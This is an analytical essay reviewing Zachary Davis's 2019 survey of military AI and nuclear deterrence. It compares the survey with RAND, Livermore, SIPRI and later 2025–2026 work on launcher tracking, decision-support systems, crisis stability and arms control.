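# Zachary S. Davis and the debate over AI and nuclear stability, 2018 to 2026

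## The debate in 2018: the RAND study and the Livermore workshop

Zachary S. Davis is a specialist in nuclear proliferation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. In March 2019 the laboratory's Center for Global Security Research published his *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, an early survey of how military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) might affect nuclear deterrence, the use of threats of retaliation to dissuade an opponent from attacking. For most of the nuclear age, deterrence has rested on the fact that an attacker had almost no hope of finding and destroying all of the other side's weapons. By 2018 several groups of analysts were asking whether software that sifts images and sensor data could change that, and Davis's survey grew out of their discussions.

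Davis came to the subject from proliferation and intelligence work. According to the Center for Global Security Research, he began at the Congressional Research Service, which writes studies for members of Congress, and later served with the State Department, congressional committees and the National Security Council. At Livermore he led the group on proliferation networks in the laboratory's Z Program, and in 2007 he was senior adviser at the National Counterproliferation Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. He also teaches counterproliferation at the Naval Postgraduate School. His edited books include *The Proliferation Puzzle* (1993), on why nuclear weapons spread; a volume on the military standoff between India and Pakistan; and several on "strategic latency", the unrealized military potential of new technologies.

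### Nuclear stability

Strategic stability exists when nuclear rivals have no strong incentive to strike first or build up their forces. Edward Geist, a historian of Russia by training, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, wrote *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit US research organisation. They divided strategic stability into three parts. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without fear of devastating retaliation. It depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Crisis stability holds when a crisis does not push either side to escalate. Arms race stability holds when neither side's forces have a gap that the other could exploit. Counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's weapons and above all its nuclear forces, threatens all three.

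These aims conflict. The surest way to deter a surprise attack is to threaten massive, automatic retaliation, but automatic retaliation could be disastrous in a crisis, when leaders move nuclear forces to signal resolve and may misread each other. In a short companion article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018), Lohn and Geist explain that a nuclear power must also assure its allies that it will fight for them while reassuring its adversaries that it will not attack unprovoked. Forces that achieve one of these goals may undermine the other. The large American arsenal meant to convince Europeans alarmed Soviet leaders, who saw it as a possible first-strike force.

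The number of rivals matters too. In the 1970s four of the five declared nuclear powers aimed their weapons mainly at the fifth, the Soviet Union. Nine states now have the bomb, and their rivalries overlap. When the United States looks for ways to track a minor power's missile launchers, Russia and China fear that the same technology will mature into a threat to their own. AI would do harm in such a world if it cast doubt on retaliation at some level of conflict, even without making nuclear war winnable.

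### The RAND workshops

Geist and Lohn looked ahead to 2040 and drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica and worked through hypothetical futures, including one in which Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an Indian invasion force withdraw. The 19 participants in San Francisco included prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories, and they disagreed about whether AI could track an adversary's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to make fakes that can fool another. That group thought the state being tracked could exploit the same weakness in machine learning to hide its launchers.

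The last workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, had 15 participants, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. When the organisers asked how to protect American forces from an AI-assisted hunt, the participants proposed attacking the enemy's sensors and communications rather than the AI itself.

All this is the opinion of at most fifty people, who spoke on condition of anonymity. They agreed that advanced AI could severely compromise strategic stability, but did not agree on how or why.

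Part of the disagreement was about AI itself. Geist and Lohn described four paths. Machines might become superintelligent and outmatch people at everything, in which case nuclear policy would hardly matter. Progress might come in a "limited breakout", for instance if a program rewrote itself until it reached the limits of its hardware. It might continue in small steps, which Geist and Lohn thought was arguably the best reading of recent trends, or it might plateau. They concentrated on the breakout and the small steps, which would both lead to similar machines by 2040, far better than people at some tasks but still fallible. They noted that a late plateau could leave many of the same problems.

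The RAND study sorted experts into camps by how they thought advanced AI would affect nuclear weapons. The "Complacents" thought the destabilizing tasks were too hard even for advanced AI, because data are scarce and decoys are plentiful. This view was probably more common among engineers in general than at the workshops, where the AI participants worried more about safety than most of their colleagues did. The "Alarmists" expected AI to make existing forces vulnerable, or to make states fear that it had, and some opposed any use of algorithms in nuclear decisions. Several had worked on earlier algorithms of this kind, and the experience had left them uneasy.

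The "Subversionists" emphasized how easily an opponent can deceive a machine-learning system, and their argument can support either of the other camps. A state that believes it can fool an opponent's tracking system regains confidence in its second-strike capability, which is stabilizing. But if it thinks it can fool the other side's early warning, it may consider striking first.

### Hunting mobile missiles

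Russia and China rely heavily on ballistic missiles that move by road or rail, because an attacker who cannot follow a launcher has to bombard its whole patrol area. AI could help the attacker find and track launchers through better intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), for example by recognising launchers in images and combining data from many sensors. Geist and Lohn used an unpublished RAND model by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers to examine how much this would help. Even an attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is could miss it, because the launcher can move away while the weapon is in flight.

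A launcher moving at speed *v* may be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt* by time *t* after the last sighting. If each weapon destroys everything within radius *r*, covering that circle takes at least (*vt*/*r*)² weapons. For example, at 30 kilometres an hour a launcher can get 5 kilometres away in ten minutes but only 1 kilometre in two, which shrinks the area to cover by a factor of 25. The number of weapons needed therefore depends heavily on flight time, which better software does little to shorten.

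In the RAND model, an attacker needs three 475-kiloton W88 warheads, arriving on Trident missiles after a ten-minute flight, to cover one launcher, or five 100-kiloton W76s. Attacking a force of 100 launchers would therefore take 300 W88s. With accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by, one or two warheads per launcher are enough, and at flight times of a few minutes even conventional munitions might work. This last possibility is especially unsettling because a leader can threaten a conventional strike far more believably than a nuclear one.

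To disarm a rival this way, an attacker would therefore have to find the launchers and station weapons near them, and would still have only minutes in which an attack could succeed. The attacker would feel pressure to strike in that time, and the defender would feel pressure to fire before losing its missiles. Geist and Lohn propose a verifiable agreement not to base or deploy such weapons within a certain distance of mobile launchers. An advantage of this proposal is that inspectors can find and count weapons, whereas they would find little to inspect in an algorithm. But the numbers behind it come from a model that outsiders cannot check, and submarines and stealthy aircraft, which can also carry cruise missiles, would be hard to police.

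Geist and Lohn also suggest that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works, because it leaves more room for fear and miscalculation. Suppose a state can sometimes find most of a rival's launchers. The rival does not know how many, so it plans for the worst by building more missiles, preparing to launch at the first sign of attack or, in a crisis, firing first. If the tracking clearly worked, the rival might give way instead, and if it clearly failed, no one would need to react. The workshop participants likewise expected the riskiest period to come just after AI enabled a new capability, before anyone understood its limits.

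Russian behaviour gives this some support. Moscow once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Worry about the mobile force seems to have led it back to a heavy silo missile, the Sarmat. The Sarmat would probably not survive an attack without active defences, which favours launching it early. Russia also developed Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to reach the American coast on its own. Geist and Lohn read the drone as a last-ditch second-strike weapon, while many Western observers saw it as a doomsday machine. Both weapons show how a state reacts to a suspected capability, but they provide little evidence about AI in particular, because the fears behind them concerned American precision strike and missile defence in general.

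### AI as a trusted adviser

The other case Geist and Lohn work through is a decision support system, software that advises a human decision-maker. They thought the United States was unlikely to connect AI directly to its launchers. But if by 2040 a machine could play parts of a military wargame better than any officer, commanders would probably treat its advice as equal to that of human advisers. Some participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence a nuclear decision, but others could, and younger participants seemed more at ease with the idea.

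The danger is automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output over their own judgment, even when the machine hasn't earned that trust. No one has fought a nuclear exchange, so there are no real data to train the system on, although human advisers lack that experience too. A more serious problem is that an enemy would want the system to fail. The enemy could hack it, put false examples in its training data, or behave in ways that set misleading precedents. Even without access to the finished system, the enemy could manipulate its inputs. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker who discovers a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI classifies as safe while the missiles are on their way. The trouble here starts when a state overrates its own AI or an enemy overrates its ability to deceive that AI, whereas in the missile hunt it started when a state overrated its enemy's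 AI.

Geist and Lohn thought AI could also improve stability. More reliable early warning could reduce the risk that a state would respond to a false alarm, such as the one a malfunctioning Soviet system gave in 1983. Better intelligence could make surprise attacks harder to prepare and allies easier to assure, and a state that needed fewer weapons to assure its allies would look less threatening to its enemies. For this to happen, rivals would need equal access to the intelligence, genuinely benign intentions and well-founded confidence in their systems, and these conditions would be hard to meet.

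A bolder idea was to share the advisory algorithm with the adversary. Designers should in any case build it to stay secure even if an enemy obtains it, and sharing it might make miscalculation nearly impossible. The adversary would also learn exactly how far it could go before triggering a response.

### Geist's later view

When Geist returned to the subject in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he was much more doubtful that AI would expose hidden forces. In *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review of the book, Herbert Lin of Stanford University explains the reasoning. Sensor data may be wrong or planted, and the data cannot give a commander the theory needed to decide what to discount. Each added source also has to fit with all the others, and the computation required can grow faster than any computer can handle. Geist said in an interview with KBIA, *A new book asks if AI can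 cause the kinds of nuclear* (2023), that a bigger computer cannot make up for knowledge one does not have.

Lin admires the book but points out that the intractability applies only to the worst possible battlefield. In ordinary cases, or where an approximate answer will do, AI might perform well enough if its designers have understood the problem. The point about countermeasures seems stronger. A state whose launchers become easier to find will add decoys and jam sensors, and it can test these measures against its own forces, which it knows better than any attacker does. Geist thinks AI would help the hider most. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, stresses Geist's view that mobility and ambiguity will continue to defeat surveillance.

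All this brings Geist closer to the Subversionists of 2017, and in the interview he named deception as the key development to worry about. The 2018 warning about perception still largely holds, because proof that perfect surveillance is unattainable will not calm a government that believes its rival has it.

### The Livermore workshop

Livermore's center began its own discussions in the summer of 2018 with Technology for Global Security, a nongovernmental organisation whose work the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) now presents as its own. IST's *AI and International Security* reports that researchers, investors and people from industry agreed at a roundtable on 29 June that AI was not "ready for primetime", because it worked in constrained settings and war zones are not constrained.

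A workshop followed on 20 and 21 September. *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) describes the workshop's central question as whether advances in AI gave Washington enough reason to rethink how it deters nuclear attack and preserves strategic stability. Five panels discussed the meaning of strategic stability, how different countries adopt AI, deterrence across domains such as space and cyberspace, the battlefield, and what the United States should do.

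Some participants said that an AI arms race had already begun. Others thought the consequences for international security were exaggerated, arguing that data were unreliable, neural networks made mistakes, and engineers often could not tell why. Both views could be right, since states can race for a technology that does not yet work. Gasser and colleagues explain that this happens because each side worries about what the others may be gaining and feels compelled to compete, which confirms the others' fears. In their closing pages, they accept that a race is under way but treat AI more as an enabling technology, one that improves many systems, than as a disruptive one in its own right.

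The workshop's view of first strikes was close to RAND's. Participants feared that AI-assisted ISR and conventional precision weapons might let a state disarm an opponent without using nuclear weapons, or appear able to, while missile defences intercepted any surviving missiles. The opponent would then have good reason to put its forces on hair-trigger alert. The participants thought it was too early for a real capability of this kind, and highly unlikely that any leader would knowingly give a machine launch authority.

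They gave more attention than Geist and Lohn to escalation from lower levels of conflict. Fast, AI-guided operations could leave little time to de-escalate, and deceived systems could hit the wrong targets. They cited the mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which did not involve AI, as a precedent for the political cost of such errors. They also expected little from arms control, because most AI is also civilian technology and verification would be nearly impossible. RAND's proposed distance limits would partly avoid that objection, since they apply to weapons and not to software.

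Gasser and colleagues concede that there was little direct evidence on any of these questions. The participants had a reading list, which Loss (2018) arranged by panel in *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*. It included the RAND study, Michael Horowitz's article on AI and the balance of power, a primer for policymakers by Paul Scharre and Horowitz, and Scharre's book *Army of None*. The list also had work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued that accurate weapons and remote sensing had already made nuclear forces easier to destroy, even without AI.

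These meetings led to two papers in early 2019. Technology for Global Security and the Livermore center published *AI and the Military* on 13 February, drawing on the June and September workshops, and Davis's survey followed in March. Davis writes that he drew on ideas developed for the September workshop. His author's note to an October version in the journal *PRISM*, also called *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2019), lists the February paper as a source. Davis's survey and IST's description of the February paper open with almost the same sentence, so it is hard to tell how much of the survey's framing was his own rather than the group's.

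## Davis's 2019 paper and how it differs from RAND

Davis's paper is 17 pages long, excluding notes, and contains no model or new data. He describes it as an attempt to frame large questions and offer first-order arguments about them. He asks which military uses of AI are likely soon, which of them could affect nuclear deterrence, and how the military balance in a region such as the Baltic or the South China Sea connects to the nuclear balance.

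### An enabling technology

According to Davis, most of what people called AI in 2019 was pattern-recognition software running on powerful computers. It could find rare items in large amounts of data, provided the user knew what to look for. He distinguished this "narrow" AI, which performs one specific task, from "general" AI, which would reproduce the functions of the human brain and was, he thought, a long way off. He concluded that AI was an enabling technology in science and business, much as the summary of the Livermore workshop had described it.

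He then sorted the military uses by level of war. He put autonomous vehicles, simulation and wargaming, and intelligence analysis at the operational level, where commanders use general-purpose forces to win battles. One of his examples is a Livermore project that used neural networks to search images, text and video for signs of nuclear proliferation. The strategic level covers anything that can affect political decisions about the scale of a war and whether to escalate it. He included ISR that spans land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, missile defence, cyber operations, and the targeting of assets such as mobile missiles.

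The levels are hard to keep separate. Davis puts Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to help locate Islamic State fighters, on the strategic side because similar software could find missiles. He also thinks the cumulative effect of tactical AI could become a "strategic-level game changer". He does not apply the modest phrase "enabling technology" to war, because he expects autonomous vehicles and robotics to revolutionise it. These views are consistent if AI greatly changes how armies fight but leaves the reasons to fear nuclear retaliation much as they were, which is roughly what he goes on to argue.

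### The main drawbacks

Davis lists twelve drawbacks of military AI. Some are ways a war could start or spread, and others are reasons AI might disappoint its buyers, such as the lack of any mechanism for integrating the scores of systems that different agencies and contractors build.

Davis begins with mutual vulnerability, in which both sides have a second-strike capability. Like the workshop's participants, he worries that very good ISR combined with missile defences could tempt one side to strike first. The targets would include early-warning radars and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and give orders. He reads Vladimir Putin's March 2018 announcement of "invincible" new weapons as an effort to keep Russian retaliation certain.

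Davis also worries about bad data, a more ordinary problem. Like RAND's Subversionists, he expects enemies to deceive AI, and he suggests that this could be its Achilles' heel. He adds that some systems report objects that do not exist even when the data seem accurate. This weakness undercuts his first worry, though he does not say so, because software that is easy to fool is a poor tool for disarming a nuclear power. The danger would remain if the attacker did not know that the enemy had fooled its software.

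Davis uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to illustrate the danger of speed. On 19 October 1962, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Ten days later, diplomacy had settled the crisis. Davis argues that battlefield AI systems, as their designers conceived them when he wrote, would take no account of negotiations and could leave diplomats too little time. He cites Paul Scharre, who had made a similar argument about speed a few months earlier. The Cuban example shows that time was valuable in 1962, but the pressure to act came from a general whom Kennedy could overrule. Faster software would matter most if it acted before leaders had decided anything, or if leaders believed the enemy's software was about to act.

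Two further drawbacks arise when many such systems share a battlefield. The systems may interact in ways that nobody designed, and an enemy will not make its own available for testing beforehand. The people supervising them may also get in each other's way. Officials often promise to keep a human "in the loop", but Davis expects many people to be involved. Officers from different services, intelligence agencies, contractors and allies would each control part of the operation, with different clearances and chains of command. Human control therefore depends partly on organisation, because better software will not settle who has the authority to stop an attack.

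The list also includes manipulation of public opinion through faked images and video, the difficulty of predicting human behaviour, and dependence on companies that sell to several governments.

### From regional war to nuclear use

Davis concludes that AI could increase the fear of surprise attack and will have mixed effects on regional stability in Europe and Asia. He also concludes that competition in military AI could strengthen deterrence under certain conditions, and that uncertainty about the technology may lead to unintended consequences.

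Davis uses Pearl Harbor to argue that surprise attack depends on willingness as well as capability. The United States knew that Japan could send a fleet across the Pacific but misjudged its willingness to take the risk. A leader with slightly better odds of destroying an enemy's arsenal would still risk catastrophe, and would have no answer to what came afterwards. Yet Davis thinks even a theoretical ability to disarm an opponent is guaranteed to provoke countermeasures, such as hardened sites, camouflage and better defences.

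Davis's regional argument starts from the A2AD forces that Russia and China built to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance. The more effective these forces look, the less America's allies can rely on its promises. Davis cites a study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, on finding and targeting deployed missile batteries. AI could help do this and coordinate the attacks that follow. If such a system worked, allies would regain confidence and could help develop it, and Moscow or Beijing would have less reason to gamble on a quick conquest. Conventional strength would support nuclear deterrence by preventing a regional war that might turn nuclear.

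But if the war happens anyway and the American system performs as intended, Russia or China would face a humiliating defeat. Davis thinks either might "escalate to de-escalate", using a nuclear weapon to offset the winning side's technological advantage. So the capability that makes war less likely may also make a war more likely to go nuclear. The overall risk is the chance of a regional war multiplied by the chance that such a war would turn nuclear. If AI halved the first but tripled the second, the overall risk would rise by half. Davis describes both effects without saying which he expects to be larger, and calls for a strategy that reinforces deterrence at both levels.

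Davis argues that competition can be stabilising when it preserves a balance of power. He expects Russia and China to eventually have their own advanced ISR, precision weapons and layered defences, so no one's advantage will last. But equal forces are not necessarily safe, because if both sides can find and destroy each other's missiles, both have a reason to fire first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how nuclear powers in that position would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous warnings seriously. The balance Davis needs depends on each side's retaliatory forces surviving an attack, and competition in ISR and precision strike makes those forces more vulnerable.

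### The launcher illustration

Davis's view of the nuclear balance is that "the fundamental calculus of deterrence remains sturdy". He offers no calculation, but a simple one gives the claim some support.

Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, and on average two or three survive. At 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 61%. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.9% per launcher.

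Missile defence improves the attacker's odds, which is why the combination worries Davis. If each surviving launcher fires a single warhead and the defences stop nine out of ten, the attacker with the 95% success rate escapes retaliation about 78% of the time, leaving more than one chance in five that at least one nuclear warhead arrives. A small arsenal is far more exposed. With only ten launchers to find, the same attacker would destroy them all about 60% of the time, even without missile defence.

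The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. One good type of decoy, or one corrupted stream of data, could hide many launchers at once. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying all 50 launchers and a 5% chance of destroying none, which would leave the entire force ready to fire. An attacker who does not know how its errors are correlated cannot tell how likely complete success is or how many launchers would survive a failure.

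In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace point out that no one can test a disarming strike on the real target. Lalwani doubts that a president would act even if an AI system claimed to know the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The defender can also add to the attacker's uncertainty cheaply, with netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster vehicles. Missile submarines are a further problem for the attacker, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

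"Sturdy" is therefore a fair description when the threat is a deliberate attack on a large nuclear power, and it has remained accurate so far. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), a study of a Russian weapon that could stay airborne for long periods, reports that experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon, despite growing American missile defences.

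On the same numbers, the defender expects to lose 47 or 48 of its 50 launchers and so has a strong reason to fire them on the first warning. First-strike stability may survive while crisis stability gets worse. Countermeasures can add to the problem. For example, Russia could launch the Burevestnik early in a crisis to keep it safe from attack, but an opponent might take the launch for preparation to strike.

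Soon after calling the calculus sturdy, Davis lists eight developments that could change the realities that stability depends on. Two of them, AI that can track submarines and AI-assisted cyberattacks on NC3, directly affect the ability to retaliate. Such a cyberattack might lead the victim to use its weapons before it lost control of them. The other six are distorted data, frequent machine errors, disinformation, a pace of battle too fast for diplomacy, unpredictable interactions between AI systems, and unexpected combinations with other technologies. In these six, war results from a mistake, anger or haste, and neither side has to conclude that a first strike would be to its advantage.

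The claim fits most of the list if "fundamental calculus" means the reasoning of a calm, well-informed leader who is considering an attack. That meaning is narrow, so the claim is less comforting than it sounds. Submarine tracking is an exception even then, because it would change that leader's reasoning, but Davis treats it as something that might "eventually" become possible. In the Rodriguez interview, Winter-Levy gives three reasons to think it remains remote: radar is of little use through seawater, the search area is enormous, and navies can mislead hunters by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

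### Where Davis and RAND part

Davis cites Geist and Lohn once, in a note to his sentence about a disarming counterforce strike, alongside an article by the strategist Paul Bracken. He shares their concern but does not use their analysis of how far a launcher can travel while a weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn also describe a precedent from the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American research project that sought to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. Davis gives missile defence a larger role than they do. The two accounts complement each other, since flight time limits how many launchers an attacker can destroy and defences affect how much the surviving launchers matter.

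The RAND study looked ahead to 2040, while Davis focused on the near term and expected AI-supported ISR to affect regional stability within five to ten years, between 2024 and 2029. The different time frames account for some of the difference in tone. Davis thought AI would not undermine recent changes in the US deterrence posture in the near term. One can assume that most existing forces will still be in service after a decade, but Geist and Lohn could not assume this over two decades.

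Perception plays a large part in both accounts, and for Geist and Lohn it is the main mechanism. Davis agrees that a suspected first-strike capability would provoke a response, but he tends to see countermeasures as limiting any one side's advantage. Geist and Lohn worry more about the dangers of countermeasures such as larger arsenals and plans to launch on warning. Davis also considers public perception, which faked video could inflame during a crisis.

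Davis disagrees most plainly with Geist and Lohn about AI advisers. Geist and Lohn expected that commanders would trust such systems by 2040, perhaps without good reason. Davis writes that decisions of war and peace "cannot, and will not, be left to predictive analytics". He argues that machine learning could not reliably predict elections or sports results, and that a system that was right 90% of the time could mislead the people relying on it. Geist and Lohn have the stronger case here, because Davis makes a good argument that leaders should not depend on such a system but gives little reason to think they won't. An AI adviser can also influence a decision without having the authority to make it.

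Geist and Lohn wanted institutions that included all the nuclear powers, as well as distance limits around mobile launchers. Most participants in their last workshop doubted that arms control could apply to AI itself, which might require measures as extreme as interning researchers. At an earlier workshop, several AI researchers had thought a control regime might work through the few factories that make advanced processors. One subgroup imagined an AI system that would monitor a treaty and rule on violations.

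Davis proposes no arms control. He recommends paying close attention to military AI so that the United States and its allies gain the greatest advantage while minimizing harm to stability and avoiding strategic surprises. He does not say what to do when advantage and stability conflict, as they do in his own account of a losing Russia or China. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is closer to the RAND position. It accepts that treaties on the old superpower model are unlikely to work among three major nuclear powers, but suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have better prospects than those elsewhere in AI or nuclear policy.

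### The PRISM version

The version Davis published in *PRISM* in October 2019 has the same argument in a different order. He moves mutual vulnerability from the drawbacks to the discussion of deterrence, under the heading "Farewell to Mutual Vulnerability?". He also moves Project Maven and the passage on defeating A2AD from the strategic level to the tactical and operational one. He now defines "strategic" actions as those consequential enough to shift the balance of power, and adds that operational actions can spill over into strategic effects. This is a sensible fix for the weak distinction between his categories.

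Much of the rewording is more cautious. Davis had called AI errors "untenable" for decisions affecting strategic stability, and now writes that they "could be untenable". In March he called AI-assisted wargames unlikely to undermine stability, but in October he adds an exception for cases where the results lead to worse decisions. He also removes "and will not" from his statement about predictive analytics, so it no longer predicts what leaders will do and only says what they ought to do. He cuts the sentence saying that AI would not undermine recent changes in the US deterrence posture.

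Davis called the fundamental calculus of deterrence "sturdy" in the March version and "steady" in the later one. The change is little evidence that his view shifted, because the surrounding argument is the same and an editor may have chosen the new word. In the later introduction, which is if anything more combative, Davis asks whether the United States could win a war fought with AI-guided weapons.

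### Davis's premises in December 2026

The premise that narrow AI was the only kind worth planning for has aged worst. General-purpose models can now work through problems they weren't designed for, including simulated nuclear crises, where *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found sophisticated reasoning. Simulations cannot show how a model would perform with real lives at stake, but these models can argue for a course of action, unlike the software on which Davis based his discussion of prediction, which extracts patterns from large data sets.

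Such advisers are also closer than either paper expected. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) recalls RAND's forecast for 2040 and describes AI as already steadily entering strategic nuclear affairs. The Pentagon gives its employees AI tools through GenAI.mil, according to an article in Foreign Affairs. Office software is very different from nuclear command systems, but officers who use it every day may find it natural to consult it in a crisis.

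Davis also wrote in 2019 that no overarching strategy existed for the complex AI-guided systems he had in mind. The US military now has an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, issued on 9 January 2026, which the Al Habtoor Research Centre describes as a plan to integrate AI rapidly across warfighting, intelligence and administration. A directive to integrate systems does not make them work together, so his warning about joint operations may well hold true for longer than his claim that no strategy existed.

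His doubts about reliability have held up better. The Foreign Affairs article argues that humans must stay in control of nuclear early warning until engineers can prevent spoofing and hallucinations, in which a model produces false information. The concern about speed is also still current. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing systems can accelerate escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Davis had expected machine learning to relieve information overload. It may do so for an analyst sorting satellite images but still leave a president with more reports than anyone can read in ten minutes.

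Analysts disagree about whether AI remains merely an enabling technology. Writing from Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) say in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that advances in AI threaten to invalidate the assumptions behind today's defence architecture. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence. The continued survival of second-strike forces supports the sceptics for now, but it is weak evidence about systems that do not yet exist.

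"Sturdy" depends most on the premise that advantages in AI will be short-lived. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the possibility that an early lead could grow until laggards could not catch up, because AI speeds up the development of better AI. That has not happened between the main rivals, and Perry World House still treats China as a global leader in AI alongside the United States. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, applies the worry to military production, arguing that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leading state could then build the equipment for a counterforce strike faster than its rivals could build countermeasures.

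Much depends on whether hiding forces stays easier than finding them and, if that changes, whether the weaker side notices in time. In the Rodriguez interview, Winter-Levy says that rivals would see a state building a vast new network of ocean sensors or missile defences and could start to respond. If the state only became much better at interpreting the data it already collects, its rivals might not know anything had changed.

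## SIPRI, Horowitz and Scharre from 2018 to 2026, compared with Davis

While Davis was writing at an American weapons laboratory, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put similar questions to experts from several rival countries. Its two-year project held workshops in Sweden on the Euro-Atlantic region, in China on East Asia, in Sri Lanka on South Asia, and in New York on all three regions.

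SIPRI published a volume of essays for each region. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the institute, edited the first, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (May 2019). Its 14 contributors included UN officials, a specialist in air power and the American political scientist Michael Horowitz. Lora Saalman edited the East Asian volume (October 2019), and Petr Topychkanov edited the South Asian volume (April 2020).

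### SIPRI's findings

The project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), combined the workshop discussions with studies of eight nuclear-armed states. It left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. All eight governments had made AI a priority but had published little about its role in their nuclear forces, so the country studies are better evidence of what these states wanted than of what they were building.

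Boulanin and colleagues expected nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly. They also thought the latest advances would take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities of any kind. For conventional war, that estimate was too slow. In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer cited Ukraine's use of AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. Davis's estimate that AI-supported ISR would affect regional stability within five to ten years looks more accurate. Adoption inside nuclear systems may still be slow, but there is little public evidence either way.

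The effect on stability would depend on how evenly matched the rivals were. If a dominant power used AI to improve its forces, a weaker rival might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. But if the weaker side used AI to protect its forces, it could restore mutual vulnerability. Boulanin and colleagues list several ways to do this, including faster and more reliable early warning, better defence of command systems against cyberattack, and delivery systems that are harder to destroy.

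Davis also thought AI could stabilise a rivalry by restoring a balance, but he meant a balance in ISR and precision weapons, which threaten both sides' missiles. SIPRI's version is safer because it depends on the weaker side protecting its own forces, and the stronger side loses only the prospect of a successful first strike.

Several experts at the East Asian workshop said that the American pursuit of "absolute security" gave a country such as China a reason to abandon its policy of no first use, a promise to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. One participant thought that American advances had not yet had much effect on the policy. Davis expected American technology to reassure allies, and he spends less time on how Russia and China might change their forces and doctrine before any war.

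Like Davis and the RAND study, Boulanin and colleagues give great weight to perception. They think AI makes misperception more likely because software is hard to see. For example, a remotely piloted drone looks the same as an autonomous one. A state that suspects its rival of gaining an advantage might react before the feared capability exists. It might join a race for AI, build more nuclear weapons, change its doctrine, put its forces on higher alert or automate its launch procedures.

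But they found it hard to imagine AI alone leading to the use of nuclear weapons. In one workshop scenario, an American ally loses control of an underwater surveillance vehicle near the Russian naval base at Murmansk and fails to tell Washington. Russia detects an unknown object and puts its naval and air forces on alert, and the United States responds in kind. The malfunction becomes dangerous only because relations are already bad, both countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, and no one explains what has happened.

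Participants thought a similar misunderstanding over a drone was less likely to lead to nuclear use in South Asia. India and Pakistan had exchanged airstrikes in February 2019, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons. That episode supports SIPRI's view that the same technology carries different risks in different places, though it cannot show what would happen in a worse crisis. Davis discusses Europe and Asia, but mainly as places where American alliances face A2AD forces.

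Boulanin and colleagues recommend four kinds of measure:

- raising awareness, so that governments, companies and civil society share a realistic picture of the risks;
- transparency, for example by publishing doctrine on military AI and disclosing limits on its use in nuclear forces;
- cooperation on shared problems such as AI safety, and on uses of AI that benefit everyone;
- agreed limits, such as a ban on fully automated nuclear command and control.

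They also suggest that early warning should combine several types of sensor with different recognition algorithms, and that trained people should check the results. A government could do this without waiting for its rivals. Transparency is harder because, as Boulanin and colleagues stress, outsiders cannot easily verify what software does, so a rival might read a published limit as reassurance or as deception. Davis proposes no such measures, although several would address dangers he lists, such as bad data and unexpected interactions between systems.

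In their 2025 paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer discuss AI outside nuclear systems. They distinguish between decision support systems that describe a situation, those that predict events and those that recommend actions. Even when a system only describes a situation, the way it presents the facts can push a commander towards escalation. Predictions may be good when physics determines the outcome, such as where a missile will land, but poor when they concern an enemy's intentions. Davis had made much the same point about predicting human behaviour. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that even a president in full control of the launch decision can depend on an understanding of the war that such systems have shaped.

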